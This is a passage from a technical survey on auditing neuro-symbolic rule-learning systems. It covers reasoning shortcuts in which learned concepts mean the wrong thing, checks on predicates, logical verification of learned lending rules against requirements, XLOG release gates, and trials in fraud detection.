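Doctors could question the asthma rule because someone had diagnosed the asthma and entered it in the record. When a neural network supplies the facts from images, text or sensor signals, a predicate's name may not match what the network detects. In their main image experiments, Evans and Grefenstette trained a digit classifier on labelled digits beforehand and then left it unchanged. In a further series, they instead let the system learn which image stands for which number, using only the right answers to the overall task. When the task was the predecessor relation, the system mapped an image of n to 9 − n, so an image of 0 became 9 and an image of 1 became 8. It then applied succ, which links each number to the next.

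Suppose the answer should be yes when the right image shows the number just before the left one. In simplified form, the learned rule is

```
target() ← image1(X), image2(Y), succ(X,Y)
```

| Left and right image | Numbers assigned | Does succ hold? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 5 and 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 and 6 | 2 and 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 6 and 5 | no | no |
| 8 and 5 | 1 and 4 | no | no |

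The system answers correctly for every pair, because one step down in the images is one step up in the assigned numbers. But it misreads all ten digits, because no whole number equals nine minus itself. Read literally, the rule means that the right image shows the number after the left one, which is backwards. An engineer who noticed this and changed the condition to succ(Y,X) would make the system miss every pair it should accept.

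In the identity task, both images must show the same number. The system could map images of 1 to 2 and images of 2 to 1, and the obvious rule, that both images show the same X, would still give the right answers. A reader couldn't tell from the rule that the two symbols had been swapped. When the task was to recognise zero, the system separated images of 0 from the rest but blurred the other digits together, because the task never required it to tell them apart.

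### Shortcuts with a fixed rule and with a learned one

Researchers use the word "concepts" for the facts that a network extracts from raw data. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system predicts labels accurately, and in line with its rules, while its concepts stand for the wrong things. Their main example is a car with two fixed rules:

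```
stop() ← pedestrian()
stop() ← red_light()
```

If the network outputs red_light for pedestrians as well as for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But its explanation for stopping at a pedestrian is wrong, and the error becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. If a person is in the road during an emergency, the network outputs red_light and the car drives on.

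If the system also learns its rules, it can learn rules that fit the faulty concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a system sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can fit these data by reading each digit only as 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtracting the second from the first.

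| First and second digit | In training? | Difference | Learned answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | yes | 0 − 0 = 0 | even | even |
| odd, odd | yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | even | even |
| odd, even | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | odd | odd |
| even, odd | no | 0 − 1 = −1 | wrong | odd |

Here the network no longer distinguishes 3 from 7, and the rule works only for the pairs in the training data, so both are wrong.

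The 9 − n solution is not a joint shortcut under Bortolotti and colleagues' definition. They accept a system if each learned concept matches one true concept after some reversible renaming, and if the rules undo that renaming. Subtracting every symbol from 9 restores the correct digits and turns the learned rule into the correct one, so the answers stay right on all pairs, including new ones. The definition is reasonable for systems whose concepts have no names to begin with, but it is too lenient for an audit, because the symbols in a printed program have names and readers will take a 5 to mean five. The symbols would also fail if another program used the same network to add digits, since it would get 11 from images of 4 and 3.

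### When right answers are enough to fix the meaning

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a task allows shortcuts depends on four things: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the loss, and the range of mappings that the network can learn. One of their small examples shows the effect of the first two. A system with fixed rules for addition learns from two pairs of images, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. It reads each image separately and may assign it any digit from 0 to 9. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

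Two more training pairs would rule out all 59. A pair of images of 2, labelled with the sum 4, would mean that 2 must mean two, and so 3 must mean three. A pair showing 2 and 4, labelled with the sum 6, would then fix 4 and 5 as well.

For systems that learn both concepts and rules, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if there are no joint shortcuts in which every true concept always maps to the same learned one, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the right concepts and rules, up to renaming. The theorem requires that the input determine the true concepts and that these determine the label. It also requires that the model gain nothing from hedging between concepts that lead to different labels, a condition that several popular designs meet.

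The first two conditions are hard to meet outside the laboratory. A blurred scan may not show whether there is a tumour, and two patients with the same findings can have different outcomes. There are also many more possible shortcuts when the rules are learned. For the odd-sum task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if it is learned.

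### Label accuracy and concept accuracy in experiments

Bortolotti and colleagues tested six systems on pairs of digits. One task was to predict the sum, and the other was to predict only whether the sum was odd. The sum task allows no shortcuts, because the sums of all the possible pairs determine every digit. In the odd-sum task, any even digit can stand for any other even digit. The researchers computed separate F1 scores for the labels and the digits. They first matched the learned symbols to the true digits as well as possible, so that simply renaming the digits would not lower the score.

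| System | Sum: labels | Sum: digits | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the true rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explainable network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
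| Ensemble of the probabilistic version | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The clearest case is the probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning, which correctly labelled nearly every sum as odd or even but read the digits no better than someone guessing among ten. Bortolotti and colleagues also measured how many of the ten symbols each network had stopped using. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning scored 0.80, the score of a network that uses only two symbols, one for even and one for odd. When the researchers fed the correct digits into the learned rules, no system scored above 0.54 on a yes-or-no question.

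In a third task, a logical formula divides pictures with two to four objects into three classes. The three systems tested on it scored 0.99 on labels but at most 0.25 on concepts. Two of them had learned their own rules, which scored about 0.01 when given the correct concepts.

None of the six is a first-order ILP system. Deep Symbolic Learning, for example, stores its rule as a truth table. Templates and background facts limit how a differentiable ILP system can adapt its rules to faulty concepts, so it may have fewer joint shortcuts. But it has the same underlying problem, because the training labels in the odd-sum task fit many readings of the digits.

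### What the remedies achieved

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. Bortolotti and colleagues left out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one when they trained the concept bottleneck network on the odd-sum task, then tested it on those pairs. They labelled the digits in some versions, and in others they trained the rule on the correct digits as well as on the network's own output.

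| Extra information in training | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, left-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule trained on correct digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All digits labelled | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling every digit was not enough, because the network could read the digits correctly while the rule was still learned without the missing pairs. An auditor could have found that the concepts were perfect and missed that the rule was wrong.

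Training on several tasks at once adds constraints. In the example with 60 mappings, 15 remain if the system must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. If it must instead predict the product along with the sum, four remain. Reading 2 as 3 and 3 as 2 changes neither the sum nor the product of the pair, so Marconato and colleagues are wrong that these two tasks together leave only the intended mapping. All three tasks together do leave only that mapping. Marconato and colleagues list multi-task training as successful on digit arithmetic but untested on driving scenes. It can also be hard to find a second task that uses the same concepts in a sufficiently different way.

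A reconstruction penalty requires the system to redraw the input from its concepts. This discourages a network from using one symbol for several digits, because the symbol would not specify which digit to draw. It does not prevent the 9 − n mapping, in which every digit has its own symbol. For a street scene, the system would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments on the odd-sum task, reconstruction did not improve the concepts or the rules, even when combined with two other methods that need no labels. One of those methods, contrastive learning, trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts. It did stop the network from merging different digits.

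Reading each object separately takes little effort and can rule out many shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two binary digits and a fixed rule that checks whether they differ. A network that reads both digits together has 15 shortcuts. If it applies the same reader to each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. Bortolotti and colleagues used this technique throughout and still got poor results on the odd-sum task.

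### Shortcuts as symmetries

The remaining swap of 0 and 1 is a symmetry, a change to the concepts that leaves every answer the same. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse shortcuts in systems with fixed rules by treating the training data as a set of constraints and checking whether more than one mapping satisfies them all. In most of their analysis, each concept belongs to exactly one network output.

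In the first example, four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The first and last digits must add up to 3, and so must the two in the middle. Eight mappings from outputs to digits satisfy both constraints. For instance, swapping the two middle digits changes neither sum.

An auditor who only tests exchanges between pairs of concepts can miss shortcuts. Suppose a network recognises the phases of a traffic light and the only constraint is the order: green, then amber, then red, then green again. Exchanging any two phases breaks the order. Moving all three along by one preserves it, so the network could label green as "amber", amber as "red" and red as "green". Takemura and colleagues prove that every task without shortcuts passes the exchange test, and they use a numerical version of this cycle to show that some tasks with shortcuts also pass.

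They also prove that checking a task for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Counting the shortcuts is even harder, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. In practice, their software took at most about half a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 mappings. An auditor can therefore often run the check before anyone trains a network.

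Removing the shortcuts took much more work on some tasks than on others. The software "pins" concepts one at a time by specifying what an output stands for. One or two pins were enough for each of the four digit tasks. A driving task with 21 concepts needed 21 pins, so the constraints did not reduce the number required. On a second driving task with 21 concepts, the method had not succeeded after 100 rounds. This failure probably comes from the implementation, since pinning every concept must leave a single mapping. The driving tasks used only a few artificial examples, and a full training set might rule out more shortcuts.

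If k wrong mappings remain and there are r concepts, identifying the right mapping takes at least $\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$ answers to questions of the form "what does this output stand for?". It never takes more answers than there are outputs in dispute. In the example with four digits, k is 7 and r is 4, so at least two questions are needed, and two well-chosen ones are enough. But each question assumes that an output has a single clear meaning. If a network detects most pedestrians, some cyclists and a few lamp posts, somebody has to look at many images to answer one question.

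### Label leakage and predicates that are cluster numbers

Some systems avoid shortcuts because they were trained with labels for their concepts. Gao and colleagues, who built NeurRL, object when researchers present such a system as learning from raw data, a problem they call label leakage. In Evans and Grefenstette's main experiments, for example, a classifier trained on labelled digits gives the rule learner the intermediate answers, so it only has to combine them. αILP's trained object recogniser does the same for shapes and colours.

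Leakage makes it misleading to claim that a system learned from raw data, but it can make an audit easier. If people labelled 50,000 digits, the symbol 4 has a meaning that an auditor can test. Evans and Grefenstette's system also learned "less than" well with 70 percent of the possible digit pairs missing from training, probably because the classifier had already fixed what each digit meant. The auditor needs to know who labelled the data and what instructions they followed.

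NeurRL avoids leakage because it groups similar stretches of a time series without any labels and uses the number of each group as a predicate. On a dataset of heart recordings, it learned this rule, in slightly shortened form:

```
positive ← pattern_2(X), region_1(X),
           pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y)
```

region_1 and region_2 are parts of the recording, so their meaning is clear. To find out what the patterns mean, Gao and colleagues highlight the matching stretches on the original signals. They conclude that the rule applies when the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between 30 and 40. Of the recordings that satisfy the rule, 83 percent belong to the positive class, and the rule covers 89 percent of that class.

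The researchers describe the highlighted stretches as "falling", but NeurRL only checks which group a stretch is most similar to. In a dataset on electricity demand, Gao and colleagues interpret another pattern as a low value instead of a trend. A stretch can be both low and falling. A doctor who reads "falling" may therefore expect the rule to apply to a signal that falls from a high level, but NeurRL might put that signal in a different group.

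γILP, Gao and colleagues' system for images, gives its clusters names with the help of language models. One of its tasks uses pictures with two separate pairs of objects. In each pair the shapes match, but the colours match in only one of them. γILP learned two rules with placeholders:

```
positive ← p1(V,R)
positive ← p2(X,Y)
```

Each variable stands for a cluster of similar objects. Given sample images, the language models described p1 as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and p2 as the same relation between circles. Gao and colleagues merged the two into a single rule that a picture is positive if it contains any two objects with the same shape and different colours.

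γILP never compares the shapes or colours of two objects. During training, it counts a placeholder as true whenever the picture contains an object from each of the two clusters. The named relation is therefore a guess about what the clusters have in common. The merged rule also covers any shape, whereas the two learned rules covered only triangles and circles. The merged rule accepts every positive picture, but it also accepts some negative ones because it ignores the second pair. Making the rules readable changed what they do, so an auditor should test the named rule as a new program.

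Three language models gave the same descriptions, which suggests that the clusters are easy to describe. But all three saw the same samples, so their agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are right. γILP also uses some outside information. In its tests on digits, Gao and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten, to match the number of digits, and supplied relations such as succ between the images.

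An auditor can test a cluster's name with two people. The first looks at examples from the cluster and writes a short definition. The second sees only the definition and uses it to sort new examples, half from the cluster and half from similar clusters. If the second person's choices often differ from the network's, the definition does not describe the predicate. Muggleton and colleagues found that familiar names make programs easier to understand, which is a reason for caution because a wrong name would make readers confident in a wrong meaning.

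### Checks on each predicate

**A labelled sample** is the basic check. Experts label some inputs without seeing the network's output, and the auditor compares their labels with that output. The sample should include enough cases in which the predicate is true. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, too few to tell whether the network finds tumours. It is better to sample separately from the scans the network marked and those it didn't. If the experts find no errors in 100 marked scans, the true error rate among such scans is probably below 3 percent.

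**A concept confusion matrix** shows where the errors go. Each row is what the input really contains, and each column is what the network detected. Here is an invented matrix for the car, with 100 images in each row:

| Image contains | pedestrian | red_light | neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Red light only | 2 | 97 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The car makes the right decision on 295 of the 300 images, but the predicate pedestrian is true for only four of the 100 pedestrians. Renaming the predicates would not help, because the first two rows lead to the same column and the output no longer distinguishes a person from a traffic light. In the 9 − n case, each row would lead to a different column, so renaming the predicates would fix the problem if somebody also rewrote the rule. Some researchers match learned concepts to names after training, but Marconato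 and colleagues point out that this works only if the network has not merged concepts.

A confusion matrix for a single concept can hide errors that depend on which other concepts are present. For example, a network might recognise pedestrians reliably except when there is also a red light. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, far too many to label. The auditor can start with concepts that occur in the same rule, since a rule with three conditions has only eight combinations.

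**Inputs from outside the training combinations** test the concepts and rules together. The auditor lists combinations that are missing or rare in the training data, then collects or stages examples of them. For the car, one might be a pedestrian at a green light. In the odd-sum experiment, F1 fell from 0.99 on familiar combinations to 0.01 on new ones, a fault that new images of familiar combinations would not have revealed. This test overlaps with the search for spurious correlations, where a system may recognise every object correctly and still use the wrong attribute.

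**Intervention on a predicate's value** means replacing the network's output with the correct value and running the rules again. If the concepts are sound, corrections should improve the final answers or leave them unchanged. With the 9 − n mapping, corrections make the answers worse. The network reads images of 4 and 3 as 5 and 6, so succ holds and the answer is right. After the correction, the rule receives 4 and 3, so succ fails and the answer is wrong. An answer that gets worse when its inputs are corrected is strong evidence that the rule was fitted to faulty concepts. However, the test misses the car's problem, because the car still stops when red_light is changed to pedestrian. An auditor should therefore also run the corrections through rules that treat the two concepts differently, such as the emergency exception.

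**Comparing several networks** requires no concept labels. The auditor trains perhaps five to ten networks from different initial weights and keeps those with accurate final answers. If some output red_light for a pedestrian and others output pedestrian, the final-answer labels do not determine what these predicates mean. Marconato and colleagues describe an ensemble method, bears, that trains its members to find different shortcuts. Without such training, all the networks may learn the same easy shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence that their concepts are right.

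### When only some predicates can be labelled

Few operators can label everything. A bank might be able to check whether a document is a payslip, but not whether a customer's letter shows "financial stress", because its own staff may disagree. Some clusters may not match anything people have a word for.

Labels for one predicate can determine what another means, but only if the rule connecting them is known to be right. If two digits add up to 9 and the first is certainly 4, the second must be 5. If the system also learns the rule, it can change the rule to fit a wrong reading of the second digit. Caution seems warranted even with full labels, because in Bortolotti and colleagues' results the network with every digit labelled still scored only 0.40 on the missing pairs.

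Labelling only a handful of examples per concept is cheaper. The network then assigns each new input to the concept whose examples it most resembles. Marconato and colleagues report a proof that this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters inside the network. In their overview of results, it prevented all shortcuts on digits and simple shapes but not on driving scenes, where full concept labels did not prevent them all either. They also warn that general-purpose AI models, which could supply labels cheaply, sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. Newer models may do better, and the auditor can measure their error rate against a small sample labelled by experts.

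No published result gives the number of labels that a real medical or driving system needs. Takemura and colleagues' bounds come closest, but they apply only when the rules are fixed and each output has one clear meaning. With a limited budget, the auditor should start by labelling predicates whose confusion could cause harm and those that the rules treat as interchangeable, like pedestrian and red_light. Correct final answers give no evidence about which of two interchangeable predicates the network has detected. If a predicate remains unlabelled, the operator can still measure how often the whole system is right, but should not give that predicate's name to a patient or customer as the reason for a decision.

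## Checking the rules against written requirements

Once an auditor knows what the predicates refer to, software can work out what a discrete program does for every possible applicant, whereas a test on 10,000 past applications covers only those 10,000. But if the decisions are made by a trained model that behaves differently from the program, the auditor can't use this analysis to tell what the model does.

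Suppose a lender has three written requirements:

1. An applicant's neighbourhood must not affect the decision.
2. The lender refuses only people who have missed a payment.
3. The lender refuses everyone who is bankrupt.

The learned program is

```
deny(X) ← pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← lives_in(X,Y), pred2(Y)
pred2(Y) ← high_default_area(Y)
```

None of the three rules reveals a problem on its own. The first contains only a helper. The second uses the address, but pred2 might be harmless, for instance if it meant that the place is outside the area where the lender is licensed. The third is about areas and doesn't mention applicants.

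Unfolding replaces each helper with its definition. Putting the third rule into the second gives pred1(X) ← lives_in(X,Y), high_default_area(Y), and putting that into the first gives

```
deny(X) ← lives_in(X,Y), high_default_area(Y)
```

The program refuses everyone who lives in an area where many borrowers default, and nobody else. It ignores the applicants' own finances.

### Tracing what a decision depends on

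Unfolding can produce an unmanageable number of rules in larger programs. Suppose deny and each helper have two rules, each with two conditions. Both conditions use the next helper down, except in the last helper, where they use the input facts. With three helpers, deny unfolds into 32,768 rules, and with four into about 2.1 billion, many of them duplicates.

Tracing dependencies takes much less computation. The software starts at deny, lists the predicates in the bodies of its rules, then does the same for each helper on the list until only inputs remain. It visits each rule once, so it can handle thousands of rules, including recursive ones. For the lending program, the inputs are lives_in and high_default_area.

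An input missing from the list cannot affect the decision, but an input on the list may have no effect either, because the rules that use it may be redundant. Here the unfolded rule shows that address does have an effect, since two applicants who differ only in their address can get different decisions. The auditor should also look outside the program to find out who drew the areas' boundaries and chose the cut-off for "high".

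### Searching for a case that breaks a requirement

The third requirement is itself a rule, deny(X) ← bankrupt(X). *Datalog Expressivity and Containment*, a university lecture by Krötzsch (2025), gives a test for whether a program implies such a rule. The test adds a made-up applicant, c, assumes only what the rule's body requires, which is bankrupt(c), and runs the program. If the program derives deny(c), it refuses every bankrupt applicant, because c could be anyone and further facts cannot undo the conclusion. If it doesn't, c is a counterexample. The lending program derives nothing about c, so it breaks the requirement.

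*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) describes a similar check based on resolution, a standard method of logical proof. The software combines the program with the opposite of the requirement, in this case that somebody is bankrupt and not refused, and looks for a contradiction. Finding one proves that the program meets the requirement.

The second requirement limits whom the lender may refuse, so the search starts from the refusals. For each unfolded rule, the software creates a hypothetical applicant who meets only that rule's conditions. In this case, the applicant lives in a high-default area and has no missed payments. The program refuses this applicant, which violates the requirement.

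Engineers may wrongly dismiss a counterexample because it looks impossible. Suppose the lender adds a requirement never to refuse anyone who lives in a low-default area, and the search returns an applicant who lives in both a low-default area and a high-default one. A bank that keeps old addresses on file has many such applicants, and the program would refuse them because of a neighbourhood they have left. If a counterexample really is impossible, the auditor can add an assumption that excludes it and search again.

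### Finding redundant rules

Suppose the program also contains this rule:

```
deny(X) ← lives_in(X,Y), high_default_area(Y), missed_payment(X)
```

The rule that mentions missed payments changes no decisions, because the program already refuses everyone in a high-default area. But a compliance officer who reads the rule may conclude that missed payments affect the program's decisions.

Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, worked out the logic behind a test for this. A general rule makes a specific one redundant if we can replace its variables with those of the specific rule so that the heads match and every condition of the general rule appears in the specific one. The same idea can be used to remove unnecessary conditions from a single rule. In their opening example, a query with nine conditions and six variables reduces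 to checking whether a relation holds between any two things. They also proved that each such rule has only one shortest equivalent version, apart from the names of its variables, so two auditors who fully simplify the same rule will get the same result.

The test uses only logic, so it misses redundancy that depends on facts about the world. If a rule requires an applicant to be both bankrupt and in debt, the test keeps both conditions unless someone adds the fact that every bankrupt person is in debt to the software.

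### The derivation behind one decision

For any refusal, the software can print the chain of steps that led to it. Suppose Ann lives in Eastside:

1. Eastside is a high-default area, so pred2(eastside) holds.
2. Ann lives in Eastside, so pred1(ann) holds.
3. Therefore deny(ann) holds.

Without the helpers, the reason to put in Ann's letter is "You live in Eastside, where many borrowers default." This is specific and accurate, as American credit law requires, but it also shows that the lender broke its own policy. Writing out the reason is a useful check because a manager who would never read the program can still object to the sentence.

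A decision can have several derivations. If another rule refuses Ann because of a missed payment, a letter that mentions only the payment is misleading, since Ann would still be refused after clearing the debt. The auditor should have the software list every derivation that contains no unnecessary facts.

If the learned rules have approve(X) as their head rather than refuse(X), a refusal has no derivation. The software can only report that no approval rule applied and list the conditions that failed. With 20 approval rules, somebody has to decide which of those failures to give as the reason.

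### New facts and exceptions

Programs without negation are monotone, which means their conclusions "always remain true when adding more facts" (Krötzsch). Suppose Ann finds a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if she cannot. After has_guarantor(ann) is added to the records, the refusal still follows, because the facts behind it are still there. A program without negation therefore cannot use has_guarantor to express the exception "unless there is a guarantor".

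The lender could add a predicate, no_guarantor(X), to the rule's conditions. Staff would have to enter this fact for every applicant without a guarantor and delete it if the applicant later provided one. If the learner supports negation, the rule could instead use the condition "not has_guarantor(X)", which holds whenever the file contains no guarantor. Missing information causes opposite errors in the two designs. The lender would approve Ann by mistake under the first if a clerk forgot to enter no_guarantor(ann), and refuse her by mistake under the second if the clerk lost her guarantor's form.

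Negation also makes the search for counterexamples harder. Consider this rule:

```
deny(X) ← bankrupt(X), not has_guarantor(X)
```

The program refuses an invented applicant who is bankrupt and has no other recorded facts, so it seems to meet the third requirement. But if the applicant also has a guarantor, the program no longer refuses them, which violates the requirement. The software therefore has to try different combinations of the negated facts. Twenty yes-or-no properties produce about a million combinations, which is still manageable, but relations among many people produce far more.

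Monotonicity can also be a useful guarantee. If a program without negation defines approve(X), adding information can never turn an approval into a refusal. If it defines deny(X) instead, adding information can never help an applicant. A lender that wants the first guarantee can't get derivations for its refusals, because the program derives only approvals.

### What software cannot decide

One rule is contained in another if the second derives everything the first does. Chandra and Merlin proved that checking this for single non-recursive rules is NP-complete, according to the thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014). Software can always find the answer, but every known method becomes extremely slow on some large rules. The thesis also reports that the problem is harder if the rules compare values, for example by requiring that debts exceed income.

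This rarely matters in practice because the rules are short. Barceló, Figueira and colleagues make the same point about database queries, which have the same logical form. *Conjunctive query containment revisited* (2000) gives a fast method for queries whose conditions contain no loops. This method covers the path rules of Neural LP and the unfolded lending rule.

Recursion is a more serious obstacle, because no software can decide, for every pair of recursive programs, whether one is contained in the other. Krötzsch's proof uses a puzzle with two lists of words. Suppose the first list is "aa", "b" and the second is "a", "aab". The aim is to find a sequence of positions that spells the same string from both lists. Taking position 1 twice and then position 2 works, because aa + aa + b and a + a + aab both give aaaab. Krötzsch shows how to turn any such puzzle into two Datalog programs, with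 the first contained in the second exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Software that could always check containment could therefore always tell whether a puzzle has a solution, which no procedure can do.

The test with an invented bankrupt applicant still works on recursive programs, because it only requires running the program once on a small dataset. But an auditor is likely to get stuck when comparing the programs from two training runs. Looking for one program's rules in the other doesn't help, because invented predicates have arbitrary names. In Krötzsch's example, two programs define "ancestor" in the same way, but one calls it A and the other calls it B. They give the same answers, yet neither implies any of the other's rules.

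Some restricted cases are decidable but can take a very long time to check. According to *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (Bourhis, Krötzsch and Rudolph, 2014), checking whether a recursive program stays within a set of non-recursive rules can take doubly exponential time. For example, 2^(2^n) steps is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Comparing two recursive programs can also take doubly exponential time when their derived predicates all have one argument, like pred1 and pred2. If the requirements use their own helper predicates, the check can take triply exponential time. These are worst cases, and a small program may take seconds. An auditor who can't wait can unfold the recursion to a fixed depth and look for counterexamples there. A counterexample proves that the program violates the requirements, but if none is found, there could still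 be one at a greater depth.

### How safe ILP is compared with deep learning

Leech and colleagues compared ILP with deep learning on several safety properties and concluded that ILP could satisfy many of them in domains that suit it. People can state requirements as background knowledge, limit the rules with templates, check the learned program with logic, and edit it by adding or removing rules. Renaming a predicate or repeating an example does not change what ILP learns. Checking whether a program meets a specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, but they think it is often easy for the programs ILP produces.

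Leech and colleagues also identify weaknesses in ILP. Changing one example from positive to negative can alter the whole program. When a learner tolerates noise, requirements expressed as examples influence the program but are not guaranteed to hold. Human values are hard to write in first-order logic, and ILP's transparency helps only when the data are already symbolic. Combinations of ILP and neural networks tend to lose ILP's safety advantages.

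Differentiable ILP is one of these combinations, and an auditor can still check and edit the program extracted from it. However, repeating an example gives it more weight in the loss, which may change the learned rules. The original system also accepts only facts as background knowledge, so a lender cannot build in the rule "refuse everyone who is bankrupt" and has to check after training whether the program follows it.

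Leech and colleagues suggest that ILP could also learn the requirements themselves. People would label examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, correct the rules that ILP learned from them, and then pass those rules to another learning system. This could help a lender whose compliance staff can recognise an unfair refusal but struggle to define one. The learned requirement could still rest on a spurious correlation, so it would need the same scrutiny as any other learned rule.

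### Release gates in XLOG

Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, describe a logic programming engine with a release procedure for rules learned by differentiable ILP. Before the procedure starts, training must have converged and somebody must have supplied held-out examples. Otherwise the rule goes to manual review. It then has to pass six gates:

- It derives every positive training example.
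- It derives no negative training example.
- It passes an audit of the new facts it produces.
- It loses none of the facts on a protected list.
- It reaches a minimum F1 score on held-out data.
- It uses only relations whose argument types somebody has declared.

Two more gates test the rule on held-out positive and negative examples supplied by the operator. A scan reports other candidate rules that explain the data, but it cannot block a release.

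This procedure is much better than releasing every rule above a weight threshold, and an operator could keep the results as an audit record. But the lending program would pass the training and held-out gates if every refused applicant in the records lived in a high-default area and no approved applicant did. None of the gates checks for forbidden inputs. Declared types can specify that lives_in links a person to a place, but they can't show whether the address is current.

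The first two gates also bring back exact-fit ILP's intolerance of noise, since one wrong training label is enough to block the true rule. When two rules fit equally well, as with the steel and busy bridges, the scan may list the alternative, but someone still has to act on it.

Dubrovin and colleagues describe this part of XLOG as a beta version that learns only rules without negation, and they did not run it on their benchmarks. Their results for another selection method in XLOG show why held-out data must be chosen carefully. The task was to learn to recognize when two people are meeting in surveillance video. After the researchers removed duplicate footage and kept related scenes together, the method chose the same rule in nine of ten rounds. On the test scenes, that rule found none of the 1,812 frames with a meeting and raised 106 false alarms. One group of scenes contained 1,323 frames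 with a meeting, and the rule worked only there.

XLOG also lets operators write a requirement as a forbidden combination of facts, such as a refusal without a missed payment, and reports an error if that combination occurs. This check covers only the applicants in the current database, so it works best after a search over all possible applicants before release, as an alarm during operation.

### Editing a rule and testing again

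Suppose the lender deletes the third rule of the lending program to stop using neighbourhoods. Nothing can then derive pred2, so nothing can derive pred1 or deny, and the lender approves everyone. Software can quickly find predicates that no dataset could make true, even in recursive programs, so this check should follow every edit.

The lender next adds deny(X) ← bankrupt(X) to meet the third requirement. The search then finds that the program violates the second requirement for a bankrupt applicant with no missed payments. No program can meet both requirements for this applicant, so the lender has to change its policy or establish that every bankrupt applicant has a missed payment on file. The written requirements conflicted from the start, but this was easy to overlook until software compared them.

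In a program without negation, adding a rule can only add refusals. The program still meets every requirement to refuse somebody that it met before, so the auditor only has to recheck the limits on refusals. Deleting a rule can only remove refusals, so only the requirements to refuse need rechecking. With negation, any edit can add or remove refusals, and the auditor has to repeat all the checks.

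The edited corridor policies of Baugh and colleagues show why one successful run is not enough to show that rules meet a requirement. In one version of the task, the agent had to stop in front of the goal and operate it like a door ("toggle") instead of moving into it. Under the edited rules, the agent moves forward if the fact a_2 is true and a_1 is false, and it toggles if a_3 is true. Two other rules cover turning right and a second case for toggling. A person can change how the rules use a_3, but not what the neural encoder detects when it outputs a_3.

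The edited policy completed the task, but the corridor has a fixed layout, so the run tested only the situations along one route. The policy should choose exactly one action at each step. If a_2 and a_3 are true and a_1 is false, the rules choose both "forward" and "toggle". If every fact is false, none of the four rules applies. The encoder may never produce either combination, but the auditor would have to test the encoder on other layouts to find out. The operator also has to measure the edited program's accuracy again before using it.

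## What trials in finance, medicine and transport show

Most tests of differentiable rule learners use games, family trees or benchmark data, where a wrong rule harms nobody. A few researchers have tried these and related methods on fraud, diagnosis and driving. Their papers print the rules, so a reader can partly audit them, and doing so reveals problems that the accuracy figures don't show.

### Fraud detection

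In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection*, Wolfson and Acar (2024) used Evans and Grefenstette's original system on PaySim, a simulated dataset of 6.3 million payments, about 0.13 percent of which are fraudulent. In the simulation, criminals take over a customer's account, transfer the money to another account and withdraw it as cash.

The full dataset needed too much memory, so Wolfson and Acar trained the system on samples of 200 or 1,010 payments. The system also cannot choose cut-offs for amounts and balances. Two other models supplied these: a decision tree, and Deep Symbolic Classification, which searches for a formula. From 10 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments, the system learned a program that reduces to one rule:

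```
fraud(X) ← transfer(X), external_dest(X)
```

The researchers turned such rules into database queries and ran them on the test data. In the table, precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable ILP | 0.973 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Deep Symbolic Classification | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.664 |
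| Decision tree | 0.971 | 0.665 | 0.789 |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 0.879 | 0.806 | 0.841 |

The XGBoost figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison with XGBoost is approximate. All four methods were about 99.9 percent accurate, but a system that never flags anything would be too. Out of 1,000 frauds, the learned rule would miss 499 and the decision tree would miss 335.

The rule's conditions probably explain why it catches almost exactly half. It applies only to transfers, so it can never flag a cash withdrawal, the second step of the fraud.

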